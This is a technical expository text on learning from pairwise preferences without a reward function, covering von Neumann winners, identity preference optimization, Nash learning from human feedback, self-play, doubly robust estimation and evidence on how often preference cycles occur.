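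C appears twice as often as B, although its average win rate against the other two is 40%, while A and B each average 55%. A policy that never produced C would lose to A if it sometimes produced B, and to C if it always produced A. A logistic reward fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair gives A and B the same reward and C 0.405 less, so a policy that maximises this reward never produces C.

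For a finite set of options, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. Wang and colleagues define it as the policy with the best worst-case win rate. Two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching policies while the other doesn't.

### What the theory assumes and what it costs

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assumes a reward but no specific link. It requires that if one policy's value exceeds another's by x, its trajectories win at least a fraction 1/2 + cx of the comparisons, for some constant c > 0. The highest-value policy then beats all others, but the answer on any particular pair of trajectories is unrestricted. The assumption holds if win rates are linear in the difference in return. A logistic link between trajectories does not guarantee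 it, because in the earlier three-outcome problem a policy with lower value won 50.5% of single comparisons.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each situation, it runs a dueling-bandit algorithm over the actions, following each action with the best policy found so far for the later steps. To reach a situation often enough, it trains a helper policy on an artificial reward that is 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise. A second version needs less interaction with the environment but more comparisons. According to the bounds, it saves much interaction only when the required accuracy is finer than about 1/S, where S is the number of situations. At coarser accuracy, a term common to both versions' bounds dominates.

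*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) also avoids assuming a reward, and instead assumes that the preference function belongs to a known class. Some such restriction is necessary because even two actions and 20 steps give about a million trajectories and 550 billion pairs, far too many to learn separately. The algorithm fits the preference function by least squares, keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, and runs the two of these whose comparison is most uncertain.

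Regret here is the gap in win rate between the chosen policy and one that beats or ties every other policy. If the preference function is linear in d features, the part of the regret due to not knowing preferences is of order d√T after T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that dependence. The bound contains no factor for a flat link, because the method never converts win rates into rewards. Flatness does matter if the class of preference functions consists of a link applied to a linear score, because the bound on the class's complexity then grows with the square of the ratio between the link's steepest and flattest slopes.

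Wang and colleagues turned the search for a von Neumann winner into a game between two players. Each player acts in a separate copy of the environment without seeing the other's copy. At the end, a person compares the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory is preferred receives 1 and the other receives 0. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, both players use von Neumann winners.

If people judge only the final situation, each player can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary chooses. Such an algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. When both players achieve this, neither could have gained much by playing differently, so their average policies are close to an equilibrium. The averaging matters because, in the cycle above, C is the best reply to A, B to C, and A to B, so a learner that always switched to the best reply would cycle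 through the three forever.

In the table, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Assumption | Comparisons for accuracy ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Higher value wins by a margin that grows with the lead | H²SA/ε² | Efficient for small finite problems |
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | Known class of preference functions | Average regret shrinks as 1/√T | Inefficient even for small finite problems |
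| Wang and colleagues, final situation | Only the last situation matters | H³S²A/ε² | Efficient for small finite problems |
| Wang and colleagues, whole trajectory | Known class of preference functions | Of order 1/ε², times the complexity of the classes | No general guarantee of efficiency |

For 100 situations, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 4 million comparisons and the third gives 4 billion. The two are not directly comparable, since ε measures error in value in the first formula and error in win rate in the third. But the game also requires a person's answer in every episode, whereas the reward-based method of Wang and colleagues requires one only when its candidate rewards disagree. With infinitely many situations and linear structure, their efficient method needs on the order of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ comparisons, so halving ε multiplies the number by 128.

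### Identity preference optimization

For language models, the simplest approach is to keep the KL penalty of RLHF and replace the reward with a win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed this as identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO avoids a separate reward model, they argued, but still relies on the assumption that rewards can stand in for pairwise preferences. Given a fixed policy μ that supplies the opposing responses, IPO maximises

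P(π beats μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) write it in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats μ)/β).

This is the formula behind DPO with the reward replaced by a response's average win rate against the opponent μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) treats that win rate as IPO's reward, with the reference policy as the opponent. So IPO still ranks responses by a single number, but the number comes from the preferences and changes with the opponent.

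The same rearrangement as in DPO gives a loss for a fixed dataset. For each comparison, with yw preferred to yl, it is

(ln[π(yw|x)/π_ref(yw|x)] − ln[π(yl|x)/π_ref(yl|x)] − 1/(2β))².

For each comparison, IPO moves the gap between the two log-ratios towards a target of 1/(2β) in the winner's favour. If a share p of people prefer y1, the targets average (p − 1/2)/β in favour of y1. For p = 70% and β = 0.1, the gap is 2, which multiplies the reference model's odds of y1 over y2 by 7.4, whereas DPO multiplies them by about 4,800. If everyone prefers y1, IPO multiplies the odds by 148, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the odds grow without limit.

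*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's over-optimisation to its implicit reward, which is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL penalty, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 1. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), describes an artificial bandit problem in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

The quantity p − 1/2 is also the reward difference under the linear link with slope 1, so on a single pair IPO does the same thing as a method that assumes that link. The two approaches differ when the win rates of several pairs are inconsistent with each other. In the cycle, with β = 0.1, the targets are gaps of 2 from A to B, 3 from B to C and 1 from C back to A. A policy's gaps around a loop must add up to zero, so no policy can meet all three targets, and minimizing the squared loss gives a policy based on the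 average win rates.

### Playing against the current policy

IPO finds a good reply to one fixed opponent, and another policy may beat that reply. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Munos and colleagues (2023), therefore looks for an equilibrium in which the policy also supplies the opponent. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study the same kind of game. One player chooses π1 to maximise, and the other chooses π2 to minimise,

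P(π1 beats π2) − β · KL(π1 ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π2 ‖ π_ref).

Both players have the same equilibrium policy π*, which satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π*)/β).

Ye and colleagues approximate it with self-play IPO, a method from Calandriello and colleagues. One round goes as follows:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a preference model which response is better, and call them yw and yl.
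3. Change the policy to reduce the IPO loss on these pairs, treating the sampled responses as fixed.
4. Sample new responses from the changed policy and repeat.

If s is the policy that produced the samples, the loss averaged over both responses and the random answers is smallest when ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] equals P(y beats s)/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If training converges, s and π are the same policy, and this becomes the equilibrium condition.

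The table applies these rules to the cycle with β = 0.1. The reference policy produces each response equally often, and every pair has the same number of comparisons. IPO's opponent is the reference policy. The last column gives each policy's win rate against the response that does best against it.

| Method | A | B | C | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.9% | 40.2% |
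| IPO | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 43.1% |
| Game with KL penalty | 47.7% | 27.9% | 24.4% | 46.9% |
| Von Neumann winner | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Self-play does not always converge. If the learner fully minimises the loss before each new round of sampling, the policies in this example spiral away from the equilibrium, because each round over-corrects for the last. Smaller steps avoid this. Munos and colleagues instead train the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, and *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes a version of IPO, called IPO-MD, that mixes the policies in the same way.

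Ye and colleagues also analyse how much data such a game needs. With a fixed dataset of n comparisons, a pessimistic method's error shrinks as 1/√n, but the data must cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible opponent. They doubt that real datasets have this coverage. They measured a KL divergence of 456 between two chat models from the same family, with 7 and 2 billion parameters, which suggests that little can be learned about one model's responses from the other's. They therefore collect new comparisons during training. A main policy plays the estimated equilibrium, while a second policy explores responses whose comparison with the main policy's is most uncertain.

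### Measured gains

In their experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced the uncertainty search with a simpler method, sampling four responses and keeping the winner of a small tournament. They began with Zephyr-SFT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and ran three rounds on 60,000 prompts. A preference model based on LLaMA3-8B was used instead of people to compare the responses, and also to evaluate responses to 3,000 test prompts. AlpacaEval 2, a separate benchmark, uses GPT-4 Preview as both the opponent and the judge.

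| Model | Win rate against offline IPO | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.1% | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.36% |
| Online self-play IPO | 78% | 17.67% |

The large gain comes with the move to online training, but the comparison includes no online version of DPO, so we cannot tell from it how much dropping the reward contributed. The two offline methods, DPO and IPO, differ in their loss but not in when they collect data, and they are level on AlpacaEval 2. Offline IPO beat offline DPO on the test prompts, but the judge there was the model that had labelled the training data. Ye and colleagues also found that the loss as written usually failed to converge, so they divided the log-probabilities by response length. The derivation of the equilibrium does not cover that change.

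Their preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner, offers more direct evidence. A reward model scores each response alone. When both were trained on the same data from the same starting model, the preference model was more accurate on reasoning questions, at 80.7% versus 74.2% with Gemma-2B and 94.8% versus 87.8% with LLaMA3-8B. In the other three categories of the benchmark, the two differed by at most two percentage points. The gain on reasoning may be unrelated to cycles, since an error may be easier to detect when two solutions are compared directly.

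Running a network on every pair of responses takes a lot of computation when there are many responses. The general preference model of Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2024) runs the network once per response, giving each a short list of numbers instead of a single reward, and calculates the win rate for any pair from those numbers. In the simplest case, responses 1 and 0 have coordinates (u1, v1) and (u0, v0), and the log-odds that response 1 wins are u1v0 − v1u0. If v is 1 for every response, the log-odds are u1 − u0, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model can also represent cycles. For example, if the coordinates of three responses are spaced evenly around the unit circle, each response beats the next 70% of the time.

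### Being right about one thing out of two

A preference model can be wrong even if it allows cyclic preferences. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Erhan Xu and colleagues (2025) rely less on this model by using the recorded preferences twice. They estimate the win rate of a new policy π against the reference policy that wrote the responses in the dataset.

One way to estimate this is to sample responses from π and ask a preference model g how often they would win, which works if g is right. Another is to reweight the recorded answers. If π is three times as likely as the reference policy to write y1, then that answer counts three times. This needs no preference model, but the reference policy's probabilities must be right. In its simplest form, the doubly robust estimate combines the two:

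average of g(y, y0) + average of w(y1) · [o − g(y1, y0)].

Here y comes from π, while y1 and y0 come from the dataset. The answer o is 1 if the person preferred y1 and 0 otherwise. The weight is w(y1) = π(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x).

If g is right, the bracket averages to zero on every pair, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term corrects for g's average error on the responses π would generate. For example, if the true win rate is 60% and g predicts 70%, the correction is −10 points. When both g and the weights are wrong, their errors multiply. If g is 10 points too high everywhere and the weights are 10% too large, the estimate is off by only one point.

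The method's main weakness for language models is that a few enormous weights can dominate the average. Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF run in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the initial policy's exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion. The method therefore suits policies that stay close to the reference policy.

### Winning more often or earning more

If a reward exists and people's preferences follow the logistic link, maximising the win rate and maximising the reward lead to the same choice when the system can obtain any trajectory with certainty. The choices can differ when outcomes depend on chance, the system has limited capacity, or the objective includes a KL penalty.

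Take a safe policy that always earns 2 and a risky one that earns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0.

| Quantity | Calculation for the risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 2 | Risky |
| Win rate | 0.3 × 99.97% + 0.7 × 11.9% = 38.3% | Safe |
| Average log-odds of winning | 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = +1 | Risky |

The same numbers apply to a language model that is better than its rival by 8 on 30% of prompts and worse by 2 on the rest. Each comparison counts as at most one win, however large the margin. Xu and colleagues give a starker example in which judges never err. A policy that earns 1 on 10% of occasions has ten times the average reward of one that always earns 0.01, but it wins only 10% of comparisons.

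Policies can form a preference cycle even when a reward exists. In another example from Xu and colleagues, with the same error-free judges, the first policy earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.01, the second always earns 0.02, and the third earns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The second beats the first in 80% of comparisons, the third beats the second in 60%, and the first beats the third in 52%. The von Neumann winner mixes the three in proportions of 24%, 5% and 71%. Its average reward is 0.265, less than the third policy's average of 0.3.

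The last row of the table shows a way to reconcile the objectives. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues recommend it in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) for data that come from a Bradley–Terry model. For each pair, the learner estimates a margin M instead of the win probability σ(M). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, M is the difference in reward, and the policy with the best average margin also has the highest value. If it doesn't, the margins can form a cycle, but the game still has a solution.

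But this reintroduces an assumption about the link, because log-odds equal reward differences only under the logistic link. Ye and colleagues mention the same alternative but use win probabilities, mostly for historical reasons.

Average reward accounts for stakes, which matter in cases like Whitfill and Slocum's example of a model that wins on style but makes a dangerous medical error. However, comparisons measure the win rate directly, while measuring stakes requires an assumed link or additional questions. If people disagree and nobody can observe how strongly they feel, aiming for average reward may not produce a higher average than aiming for the win rate, since Nash learning had the best worst-case guarantee in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues.

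Voting theory also supports the von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues cite a result that it is the only solution concept that is consistent in two ways. First, if two groups of people would each choose the same mixture of responses, the combined group would choose it too. Second, adding a near-copy of a response does not change how often the policy produces the other responses.

Average win rates lack the second property. In the opening cycle, A and B tie at 55%. Adding an exact copy of C to the dataset lowers A's average to 50% and raises B's to 63%, so a learner that ranks responses by average win rate now favours B. The von Neumann winner still produces A half the time and B a sixth of the time, and it divides the remaining third between C and its copy.

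### Long-term decisions

The algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues and the general version of Wang and colleagues' game compare whole trajectories and allow policies that depend on the entire history, which is impractical when a system acts for thousands of steps. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' model, the Markov decision contest, people instead compare two moments, each consisting of a situation and an action, and the margin M applies to that pair. The model compares two policies by averaging the margin over random pairs of moments, with one moment in each pair drawn from each policy's long-run behaviour. The best policy has an average margin of at least zero against every other.

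They prove that some policy that depends only on the current situation is optimal, even among policies that use the full history, though it may have to be randomized. The proof requires that every deterministic policy eventually keeps the system within a single set of recurring situations, so that long-run frequencies don't depend on where the system starts.

The result also makes the exact computation feasible. With 100 situations and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and a standard method for solving games would have to consider them all. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead describe a policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. These frequencies satisfy linear equations, so a linear program with 501 variables and 901 constraints finds the optimal policy.

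Hedged Policy Iteration is meant for larger problems. It estimates how much each action would improve the long-run margin against the current policy. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times that estimate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After K rounds, the policy whose visiting frequencies are the average over those rounds is within order 1/√K of optimal.

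They compared two versions with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which receives one preference per episode, on simulated robots with episodes of up to 2,048 steps. On 11 standard tasks, one version learned significantly faster than SPPO on seven and significantly slower on one. The other was faster on six and slower on one. Both also learned faster than SPPO on two other tasks with cyclic preferences. In one of these, tall postures are preferred to fast movement, fast movement to stability, and stability to tall postures, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each.

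Hedged Policy Iteration's speed depends on detailed feedback. It uses a margin for every moment, and when Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the margins over longer stretches, performance fell in most tasks. In the 11 standard tasks, the margin was the difference in the task's reward. Those results show that the method learns efficiently over long episodes, but they don't test whether dropping the reward helps. The model also can't represent preferences that depend on how moments fit together, such as a preference for stories whose endings match their beginnings.

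### How often preferences form cycles

Individual people sometimes choose in cycles. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imagined marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 students gave circular answers. Choosing whichever option is better on two of the three features can produce such a cycle. Colaço Carr and colleagues give a robot's position, speed and stability as a modern equivalent of these features.

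Wang and colleagues cite a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found repeated cycles in choices between gambles. Six of the eight students in his main experiment showed cycles, but he had picked those eight from 18 because a preliminary session suggested they would. The study therefore shows that cycles can be systematic, but not how common they are. In the later experiment by Ballinger and Wilcox, the data usually did not reject strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that rules out cycles.

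Groups can form cycles more easily than individuals. If a large population's rankings of three options were random, the majority preferences would form a cycle 8.8% of the time. Real opinions aren't random, and cycles are rarer when many people agree about quality. Among the language models that Tang and colleagues examined, Elo ratings predicted comparisons as well as a method that can represent cycles, so any cycles were too weak to improve predictions. That result averages over many prompts, and cycles might be stronger among responses to a single prompt.

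Ye and colleagues suggest another sign, which is that Bradley–Terry reward models agree with only about 70% of human answers. This is weak evidence, because noise alone would produce the same figure if people split 70 to 30 on every pair. A direct measurement would need many triples of responses, with many answers on all three pairs in each triple. The usual dataset cannot supply these because it has only two responses per prompt.
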